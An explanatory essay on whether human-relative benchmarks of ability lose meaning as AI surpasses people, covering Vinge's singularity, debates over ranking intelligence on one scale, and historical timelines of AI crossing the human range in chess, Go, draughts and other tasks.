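# Human reference points and their possible loss as AI surpasses human ability

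## What it would mean to lose the human reference point

People usually judge someone's ability by comparing them with other people, and they now judge machines by comparing them with people too. Some researchers and writers worry that this comparison will reveal little about AI systems once they far exceed human ability. Because people also judge themselves and one another by such comparisons, losing the human reference point could unsettle matters that have little to do with computers, such as what it means to be good at one's job.

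In ordinary speech, people often describe someone's ability by comparing it with other people's. A teacher who says that a fifteen-year-old writes like a graduate is comparing the student's essay with others she has read by people of various ages. When members of a chess club say that a newcomer plays like a master, everyone there knows roughly what to expect from the newcomer's next game. Schools make the same kind of comparison when they give a child a "reading age" of twelve, which means that the child reads about as well as the average twelve-year-old.

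Specialists in AI do the same. As a student, Jakub Pachocki, now chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, thought of mastering the board game Go as a distant milestone. A program reached it in 2016. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, machines then passed the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass for a person) and learned to solve mathematical problems much sooner than he had expected.

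This shorthand works for people because listeners can infer a person's other abilities from the one mentioned. Someone who writes like a graduate can probably also follow instructions and notice when a question makes no sense. The same inferences go wrong with AI. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* observed that, around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, the leading systems could solve "Ph.D-level" problems in mathematics and science but could not reliably decide which questions needed thought before answering.

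### Terms

*Human-relative reference points* are levels of human performance against which people judge an ability, such as those of the graduate, the master and the average twelve-year-old. People's *frame of reference* is the whole set of these points, which they use to judge machines, other people and themselves. *Human level* means performance roughly equal to a person's, but the phrase is nearly meaningless unless someone specifies which person and which tasks. The *human range* of a task is the span from poor human performance to the best.

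A *human baseline* is something more exact, the measured score of a specified group of people on a test that AI systems also take. If forty law graduates sit the same exam as a model, their average mark is a human baseline. The remark that the model "writes like a lawyer" doesn't qualify because it reports no measured human score.

Most writers take their definition of *superintelligence* from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book of that name describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. As IEEE's *hyper intelligence* points out, "virtually all" excludes systems that beat people only at a bounded set of tasks, such as chess engines. It also allows for tasks with a ceiling, such as noughts and crosses, which a careful child can already play perfectly. Bostrom's phrase doesn't specify which humans a superintelligence must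 exceed, but this subject calls for the demanding reading, in which it must exceed the best humans in each domain.

### Four things people could lose

"Losing the human reference point" can refer to the loss of several different abilities. People could lose the ability to measure AI, that is, to say how capable a system is or which of two systems is more capable. They could lose the ability to understand its work, so that nobody can follow why a proof or program is right. They could lose the ability to judge themselves, if being "good at mathematics" stops meaning much in comparison with a machine. And they could lose the ability to predict the future, because forecasts rely on knowing how quickly people get things done.

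Any of these can go while the others stay. OpenAI supplied a clear case in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies adopt a common measure with no human performance in it. A language model works by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To score it, researchers take a text that the model has not seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that in fact came next. Over *N* tokens,

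log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (the sum of log *p* over all *N* tokens).

A lower score means better prediction, and the scale continues past any human level without a break. OpenAI can therefore keep measuring its models on it, but cannot reliably predict what a model at a given score will be able to do. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in The Free Press Journal, reports OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, with "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appearing below 0.8. Pachocki said it was not obvious beforehand that those abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more between 0.7 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

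Another substitute uses people as judges but doesn't measure their own performance. On the website Arena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reported that in the week to 22 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general table with 1527 points, 24 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Under the standard chess formula, a lead of *d* points gives an expected win share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), or about 53% for 24 points. These ratings rank the two models without comparing either to how well a person would have answered. They also reflect what voters like, which is only a loose guide to ability, as IT之家 itself warned.

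People may stop understanding a machine's work while they can still judge its quality. Willison (2026) relays a complaint by the software developer Theo Browne about GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that OpenAI released that November. Browne had asked it to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours in, it stopped to ask him which of two obscurely named video files one of its own components should write to, a question he had no way of understanding. He could still have played the finished level and said whether it was any good. The trouble here looks more like bad communication than thought beyond human reach. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. Still, the case shows that people can lose track of what a machine is doing well before it reaches superintelligence.

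In chess, a person can predict the outcome of a game without understanding the moves that lead to it. A club player facing a strong engine cannot foresee its moves, and often cannot explain them afterwards, but can be nearly certain of losing.

In Go, the loss affected how players judged themselves, though everyone could still tell who was winning. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, who later retired, saying that his reason for playing had vanished. *Peri-Singular*, a 2026 essay by Pesce, compares his decision with that of players who stayed and learned from the machines. One of them, Kim Chae-young, said she needed time to abandon everything she had learned before. These players came to understand more about Go than they had before machines surpassed them.

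### From Vinge's wall to an identity crisis

The worry is about as old as AI research. Pesce quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1948 that people were unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and guessed in 1950 that the feeling would be strong among intellectuals, since they value thinking most. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge turned the discomfort Turing described into a claim about knowledge.

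Vinge first tried the idea in print in *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and stated it in full ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and from this he inferred that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that such an intelligence would speed up progress, including progress in making still more intelligent successors, a step he took from the statistician I. J. Good. He compared the change to the gap between humans and other animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times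 faster. Machines that ran those experiments faster still would, he argued, open an equally wide gap between themselves and humans.

Vernor Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993), in the version he revised slightly for *Whole Earth Review*, that at the singularity "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, because their job was to extrapolate from technology and they increasingly met "an opaque wall across the future".

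This is mainly a claim about prediction, and the support for it is thin, consisting of a hardware trend, an analogy and the difficulties novelists had in their work. Vinge also speculated about what lay beyond the limit he had described. He imagined minds that copy and merge parts of themselves, and he thought that some notions of ethics would still apply among them.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind of a higher kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight. People could describe a weakly superhuman system in human terms, as a competent engineer who does a year's work in a minute. But just as no number of dogs amounts to an engineer, no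 multiple of a human would accurately describe a strongly superhuman system.

More recent writers have focused less on prediction and more on how people judge themselves. On 12 May 2025 the online magazine *The Free Press* published "AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?" by the economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The magazine's editor, Weiss (2025), wrote in *Today at 4 p.m.* that the essay's thesis was that AI will create "the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced", and that the essay was also about how to survive it. Cowen and Balwit ask, among other questions, what exactly is special about human minds and what is left for the species to do, as quoted by Rainie (2025) in *The mixed impact AI systems will have on the essence of being*.

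Cowen chose personal passages for *How will AI change what it means to be human?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. Balwit writes that a skill she took pride in is now obsolete. Cowen, then a 63-year-old tenured professor, says he does not fear for his own future but still asks himself every day how he will stay relevant. He expects to keep his job, so his case distinguishes the identity crisis from the more familiar fear of unemployment.

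Such a crisis may not require superintelligence. Rinehart (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Getting AGI-Pilled*, describes when the law professor Nita Farahany realised that language models could produce writing to rival a person's. He writes that the categories by which people understand themselves are "destabilized" at such moments, and that people cannot say how they differ from the machine. The machine in his example only matches a thoughtful essayist. People may therefore find it harder to judge themselves even while human comparisons still work well for measuring AI.

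### The argument in five premises

The concern is easier to test as an argument. The one below is a reconstruction from statements like these, and no single writer necessarily accepts all of it.

1. People judge ability mainly by comparison with other people.
2. AI will go far beyond the human range.
3. Beyond that range, comparisons with humans stop informing people.
4. People will not form substitutes quickly enough.
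5. People who lack both the old reference points and substitutes for them come to harm.

The conclusion is that AI far beyond human ability will harm people by taking away their reference points. The first four premises imply only that there will be things people cannot judge, and the fifth is needed to show that this harms them.

The word "mainly" matters in the first premise because people also judge by results. They can see whether a bridge stands, whoever designed it. The more they can rely on checks like that, the less they need the graduate and the master as reference points.

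The second premise is a forecast, and part of it had come true by late 2026. Noam Brown of OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains" (quoted by Mowshowitz), though *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which ranked it first overall on a test of professional tasks, found it bad at software engineering. AI progress has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity on a set of OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

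The third premise can be explained with a ranking of everyone who does some task, from worst to best. A system that beats some of these people and loses to others has a place in the ranking, and that place indicates how capable it is. A system that beats everyone ranks above all of them, and so does its successor, even if the successor wins ninety-nine games in a hundred against it. "Better than any human" describes both systems, so it doesn't distinguish them. If the systems are only weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, people can still compare them in human units, such as years of expert work per hour.

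The fourth premise depends on AI changing faster than people do, so slow AI progress would weaken it even if the rest of the argument held. Pesce recalls suggesting to Vinge at dinner that the change would have a long run-up, and Vinge roared back, "You're a GRADUALIST!" The premise also needs a separate test for each kind of loss. People have already built substitutes such as log-perplexity and Arena ratings, but these measure machines and don't help a translator judge whether she is still good at her work.

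The essayists disagree about the fifth premise. Rosenberg, in *What happens the day after humanity creates AGI?*, imagines being alone in a lift with a phone that is smarter than he is, and fears that people will come to trust the voice in their earbuds over their own thoughts. He concedes that some experts expect the same devices to make people feel more capable. Pesce expects people to grieve and then recover, as the Go players did. Rainie, whose research centre had asked scores of experts similar questions, reports mixed views on how far the change would be for the worse.

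## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale with humans on it

The forecast that AI will go far beyond the human range assumes that such a range exists. This is easy to accept for a single task such as chess, where players have ratings and engines long ago passed the highest human one. To rank intelligence as a whole, someone first has to decide how much chess, contract law and remembering to collect a child from school each count toward the total.

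### The linear model

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use the term "linear model" for the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. They find it in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that, on any reasonable measure of general intellectual ability, the best AI was far below the "human baseline", by which he meant people's general ability rather than a measured score. He thought a machine might one day roughly match that baseline. If its abilities kept growing, it would match the combined intellect of all humanity and eventually reach "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond that combined intellect. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, includes one more stage after human level, "crossover", at which the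 AI supplies most of what goes into its further improvement.

"Linear" refers to the ranking, not to the speed of progress. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion imagines a steep curve of intelligence over time, which can be drawn only if intelligence can be measured as a single quantity.

Bostrom knew that animals and machines already beat people at particular things, such as bats at interpreting sonar and calculators at arithmetic. He still ranked machines below humans because they lacked the general intelligence to replace people in every area.

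Ranking intelligence on one scale comes naturally because it roughly works for people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise in a single statistical factor, *g*. The writer Sarah Constantin asked why *g* shouldn't extend some way past the cleverest person who has ever lived. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reproduces the psychologist Steven Pinker's answer in the blog post *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker defends *g* for comparing people but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. He compares it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Better swimmers may also be better fencers on average, but nobody can extrapolate from that to a "superathlete". He adds that since the 1970s a few lines of code have been able to beat everyone at parts of an IQ test, such as recalling strings of digits, but that this doesn't help a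 computer drive a car or cure cancer.

The shorthand "writes like a graduate" relies on this correlation, which researchers found in humans and which chatbots need not share.

### The case against a "human level"

Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize human-level intelligence as a shifting, vague and "arguably unprincipled" standard. They call it shifting because people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it.

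To show how vague the idea of an intelligence level is, they ask readers to imagine measuring it properly. A researcher would list every type of cognitive task, give each a weight, measure a system on all of them and combine the results into one number. One model for doing this might give the system a level of 3.56, but there would always be another, about as plausible, that gave a very different number.

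People also disagree about which humans "human-level" refers to. In the comments on the forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, one reader took the phrase to mean the average person, and another took it to cover anyone from the 10th percentile to the best. A third, a physics graduate, doubted he would pass the test for human-level intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus. The post's author couldn't see why overtaking the median person should mean more than overtaking someone with an IQ of 107.

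The complaint that the standard is unprincipled is about choosing our own species. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that apes presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling", so AI could be measured against apes instead. Humans learn languages easily but reason poorly about abstract propositions and have tiny working memories, so a scale built around human strengths will favor humans.

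In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet had already defended the human-centred scale. He argued that nobody can measure intelligence without first saying what it is for, and that tasks relevant to humans are the only ones researchers can meaningfully assess at present. His position is the stronger one for anyone worried about people losing their reference points, because people want to know how machines do at the things people care about, and a scale that was fair to apes and dolphins wouldn't show that. But his defence offers no way to weigh one human concern against another, so the scale remains vague.

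If a single trait drove performance on every task, researchers could measure that trait without deciding how much weight to give each task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any such trait exists. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is little reason to think it depends on the same trait as solving verbal puzzles. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the more goals and environments it covers. Nobody has a definitive list of those goals and environments, so there is no definitive way to weight them.

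### An example with three tasks

Suppose that two AI systems and an experienced office worker take three tests, each marked out of 100. The scores below are invented.

| | Mathematics | Contracts | Errands | Total if mathematics counts half | Total if errands count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 55 |
| System B | 40 | 60 | 80 | 55 | 65 |
| Office worker | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

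A university choosing an assistant for its mathematicians might give mathematics half the weight and the other two tests a quarter each. System A then gets 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 70, ahead of the office worker, with System B last. A busy household might give errands half the weight instead, which puts System B first and System A last. Both weightings are reasonable, so the two buyers disagree about which system is above human level even though they accept the same scores.

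Researchers who build such scales have to make the same choice. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human cognition and weight each at 10% to reward breadth. This is sensible, but the scores can be combined in other ways. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recombines them using geometric means, which multiply scores together instead of adding them, so that one very low score drags down the total. If System A scored zero on errands, the university's sum would still give it 62.5, above the office worker, while a geometric mean would give it zero.

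The weights affect every score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale except 100%, which a system reaches only with full marks in every ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fall short of 100% because their abilities are too uneven, with long-term memory among the weakest.

### Strange intelligence and savants

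Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose asking how similar a mind is to ours before asking whether it is higher or lower. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, either outwardly in its behaviour or inwardly in the mechanisms behind that behaviour. Dogs, for example, are more familiar than octopuses. AI is a "strange" intelligence, the strangest that people have met, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect it to combine superhuman and subhuman ability, sometimes within one field.

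Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main illustration comes from programs that label images. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but a normally reliable program mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments indicated that the programs respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Critics instead took the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. Yet humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. On this view, neither a single absurd mistake nor a brilliant exam result shows whether a system ranks below or above people.

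Recent AI agents make mistakes of this sort. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* relays a TechCrunch report on ShellBench, a test of personal chores involving emails, calendars and receipts. The researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions, and the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all three runs in fewer than half of the tasks. On one task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school 79.5% of the time. A person with similar mathematical ability would be very unlikely to forget the child that often. Mowshowitz found the later GPT-6.2 Astra brilliant but poor at working out what users want, which fits the same pattern.

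Chilson and Schwitzgebel were building on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. Her *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) calls today's chatbots "savant systems", meaning they have extreme abilities by human standards along with serious deficits. (*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) had used the word more loosely, counting even a pocket calculator as a savant.) Schneider groups savants and superintelligences as "hyperintelligent" and contrasts both with "strict AGI", a system whose cognitive abilities are indistinguishable in practice from a normal human's.

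Schneider doubts that anyone will ever build strict AGI. Chatbots can already write a ten-page paper in seconds. To make one humanlike, engineers would have to fix its weaknesses and also limit its strengths, and she sees no reason why they would limit its strengths. A savant AI could therefore become a superintelligence without ever resembling a person. If she is right, people who are waiting for humanlike AI as a warning that superintelligence is close will not get that warning.

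Someone who believes in the linear model can accept most of this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves compare intelligence to a mountain, where every climber who reaches the summit must pass the three-quarter mark, though by different paths. Likewise, a system could match humans in overall ability while having different strengths and weaknesses. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

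### Adaptability instead of generality

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that even human intelligence isn't general. They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, is "actually any good at chess". Their answer is that he isn't compared with the best computers, and that he looks good because people in general are bad at chess. They argue that evolution fitted humans for survival in the physical world, and that humans feel general only because they can't see what they are unable to do.

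Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general as a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

One proposal would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans can't. The natural measure is how quickly a system learns a new task. For a single task, that is much clearer than general intelligence. Comparing systems across many tasks is still difficult, because a system might learn languages in an hour and never learn to cut hair, and somebody must decide which tasks are "important". The proposal also still uses people as a reference,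 since the system has to exceed them, but it makes the comparison on each task rather than overall.

### When the weights stop mattering

All of these objections depend on systems being better than people at some things and worse at others. A system that beat every person at every task that matters would be above humans however anyone did the sums. Let *s* be the system's score on a task, *h* the best human score on it and *w* the weight of that task, where no weight is negative and at least one is positive. If *s* > *h* on every task, then

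the sum of *w* × *s* > the sum of *w* × *h*

for every choice of weights. The system would outrank even an imaginary champion who combined the best human performance at everything.

Aaronson put a version of this to Pinker. He wrote that people can regard aeroplanes and smartphones as mere tools because people can still do so much that the devices cannot, and asked what happens when devices "can do everything important that we can do, much better than we can". Pinker answered that the word "everything" obscures how hard each item is, giving self-driving cars as his example, and doubted that anyone had a reason to duplicate a whole human. Those are reasons to expect such devices to take a long time to arrive, but they don't restore the objection to ranking, because Aaronson's scenario doesn't rely on *g* or any other single quantity.

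The objection also weakens gradually, well before a system wins at everything, because a critic who wants to rank the human higher has to defend stranger and stranger weights. In the invented example, if mathematics and contracts equally split the weight not given to errands, the office worker beats System A whenever errands get more than 40% of the weight. If System A's errands score rises from 30 to 50, errands must get more than two-thirds of the weight for the office worker to win.

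*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that researchers compare a system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, such as reasoning and attention, and report the whole profile. They could then show that a system scores above the median person on all ten, or at the 99th percentile on all ten, without deciding how much each faculty counts. They would still need weights within each faculty, for example to combine many reasoning tests into one score.

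Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is slightly weaker than the argument needs, since it requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains. The 2021 paper that counted calculators as savants also charts an imaginary superintelligence that is ahead of humans in all but three of twenty domains. A stubborn critic could still dispute its overall superiority by giving those three nearly all the weight.

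Beating humans at everything also doesn't determine how AI systems rank against each other. If one system scored 95, 75 and 70 on the three tests and another scored 70, 75 and 95, both would beat the office worker on every test, but the university and the household would still disagree about which system was better.

### The gaps that remain

No AI system was ahead of humans at everything in late 2026. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) directly compared machine-learning methods designed by AI agents for six tasks with the best methods people had devised. The agents matched or beat the best human method in ten of 72 combinations of agent, task and reference material. Eight of those ten were on one task, recognising emotions in text. On one forecasting task, the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than that of the best human method.

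Judgement looks like the most important gap between AI and humans in intellectual work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been quicker in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by automated trial and error.

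In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick describes the same weakness in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He asked it to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors and thought the work would have taken a person months. But the first version was joyless, the next was a children's game about ringing bells, and the model detected neither problem. A research paper it wrote for him was 182 pages long because it responded to each criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, and admits that he sometimes can't tell whether it lacks taste or his instructions were at fault.

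Some low AI scores are weaker evidence than they seem that humans do better. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) describes a test by Google DeepMind and the firm Artificial Analysis that used 200 professional projects, such as finding inconsistencies in an architect's drawings. Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 56.6% on the harder criteria. This is the weighted share of requirements it met, and human specialists might miss some too.

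The gap is plainer in physical work. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. They also write that humans are more reliable over long tasks, better at sensing when they are wrong, and able to learn from far fewer examples. But much of their evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and they acknowledge that the human lead has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next.

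A comparison limited to cognitive tasks can leave out robots. It is harder to leave out judgement and consistency, because almost every job needs them, so the objection to a single ranking still held in late 2026. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI is built differently from brains. They may be right, but the remaining advantages could be trivial.

People can therefore lose the human reference point in two ways. In chess, the reference point was the rating of the best human player, and machines passed it. For intelligence in general, people never had a single point and instead inferred a person's other abilities from one of them. That inference fails with a system that excels at mathematics but forgets the child. This second loss is already happening and doesn't depend on superintelligence.

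## How wide the human range is and how long AI takes to cross it

Even on a single task, where ranking is easy, people can rank an AI among themselves only while its ability is within the human range. How long that lasts depends on how wide the range is and how fast AI improves. If the range is narrow, people will barely have got used to AI performing like a beginner before it outperforms everyone.

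The width of the human range can mean the gap in performance, such as the number of rating points between a beginner and a world champion. It can also mean the work engineers must do to turn a program that plays like the beginner into one that plays like the champion. These can differ a lot. For example, a program that multiplies two-digit numbers needs hardly any changes to multiply ten-digit ones, though very few people can multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads.

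### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known argument that the human range is narrow comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s. In a 2008 essay, he argued that people exaggerate the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein. Their brains have nearly the same design, while a chimpanzee's differs much more, so the two would be in almost the same place on a scale of intelligence that starts with mice.

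This implies that AI would cross the human range very quickly. A 2017 Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, gives an example in which AI matches mice in 2020 and chimpanzees in 2030. If mouse, chimpanzee, ordinary person and genius were equally spaced, AI would be expected to match an ordinary person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, it might match the ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January, which Alexander said would be "pretty disorienting".

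Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, accepts that human brains are very similar but thinks this is little evidence of how hard it is to build a clever one. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) compares brains to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow rocket car may simply have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon because the car already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. An enthusiast's home-made car that can't yet keep up with the slowest of them lacks that design work and might need two centuries of it, so the similarity of the rocket cars is no reason to expect the home-made one to be racing soon. In the same way, Einstein's brain may have had the same design as everyone else's but fewer faults.

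Grace also points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI surpassed the abilities of dead people long ago and did not then quickly surpass those of living people. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and said her point was that brains can look alike in structure and still differ in important ways.

The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of whatever design they had. Grace answered that the best AI is by definition the best anyone has built, so it would be strange if engineers had a good design but only broken versions of it. This reply was stronger in 2015 than it is now, because developers often improve a language model by building a larger one of much the same design and training it for longer, which is closer to making a better copy of a design than to inventing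 a new one.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that harmful mutations would make people vary a good deal no matter how hard brains are to improve. New mutations appear in every generation while natural selection removes old ones, and the balance between the two helps determine how much people differ. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. The argument removes Yudkowsky's reason for expecting AI to cross the human range quickly, though AI Impacts acknowledges that it gives no reason to expect a slow crossing.

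Measured performance varies widely. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the largest group. In one year of the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. All these people had chosen their field, so the whole population presumably varies more. However, some of the difference comes from practice and motivation, and none of these figures measures engineering work.

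### Alexander's attempt at a reconciliation

Alexander found Yudkowsky's logic and Grace's evidence about equally convincing. He accepted that mutations could make people vary, but he didn't think they explained why the variation should look large next to the gap between people and mice.

Alexander wondered whether the width of the human range depended on the task. A brain solves hard physical problems when someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second. Chess beginners may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while masters have found a more direct one. That would make the human range in chess unusually wide.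 But brains are well suited to driving, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

Alexander also suggests that machines spend little time at a general human level, but are far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others. Self-driving cars, for example, had quicker reflexes than any person but coped badly with ice. This fits the uneven abilities of recent AI systems. Alexander still found it surprising that such mixtures so often average out within the human range. One of his readers suggested that people only hold contests where both sides have a chance, so nobody races a person against a spreadsheet.

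Alexander's last explanation replaces Yudkowsky's scale with a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reaches chimpanzee level in five years is gaining four points a year. At that pace it needs another 45 years to match Einstein, and spends more than 37 of them between the village idiot and Einstein. The numbers are invented, and he had only weak evidence for anything like them. In one sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread not much smaller than the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's.

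If he was right, slow progress would keep AI within the human range for decades. But evolution would also have produced an enormous gain in intelligence in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works. He compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger. He wasn't confident in any of this, and said he was having trouble thinking of another explanation.

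### Six measured crossings

Past cases of AI crossing the human range are better evidence than drawings of a scale. In a series of short studies, AI Impacts (2020) estimated how long the crossing took at particular tasks. The table also includes the time from the first attempt to the bottom of the human range, because Yudkowsky's argument is about how these two times compare.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years to cross | Years before that |
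|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best human rating | about 49 | about 0 |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, above the top-ranked player | over 30 | under 19 |
| Draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, level with the world champion | about 38 | about 4 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | about 20 | about 0 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1996, just below expert | 2016, slightly above expert | 10 or 20 | not given |
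| ImageNet pictures | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 | over 14 |

Chess has the clearest scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program rated about 800, a typical beginner's rating, although the source for that figure is poor. Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. The study therefore ends the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the highest human rating was 2851. Programs gained about 43 points a year on average over that period. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka, so programs passed the top of the human range at roughly their usual pace.

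The averages can hide sudden jumps. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives a crossing of more than thirty years, but most of the last stretch took months. Alexander recalls that no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, and that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol the following March. A beginner could have watched programs improve for decades, while professionals had about six months between the first machine that could challenge them and one that beat nearly all of them.

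Some of the starting and finishing points are guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates beginner-level play to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a program on television. Nobody seems to know how well it played, but AI Impacts treats a jump in IBM's share price after a demonstration to shareholders as weak evidence that it was at least as good as a beginner. The finishing point is more certain because the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion in 1994.

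For the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) concluded from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs that such programs could beat a new player as early as the game's release in 1998. He ends the crossing with the win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who seems to have ranked 13th on the circuit in the year of the match. AlphaStar may not have been better than the best humans, and how it compares with people depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than a human hand can.

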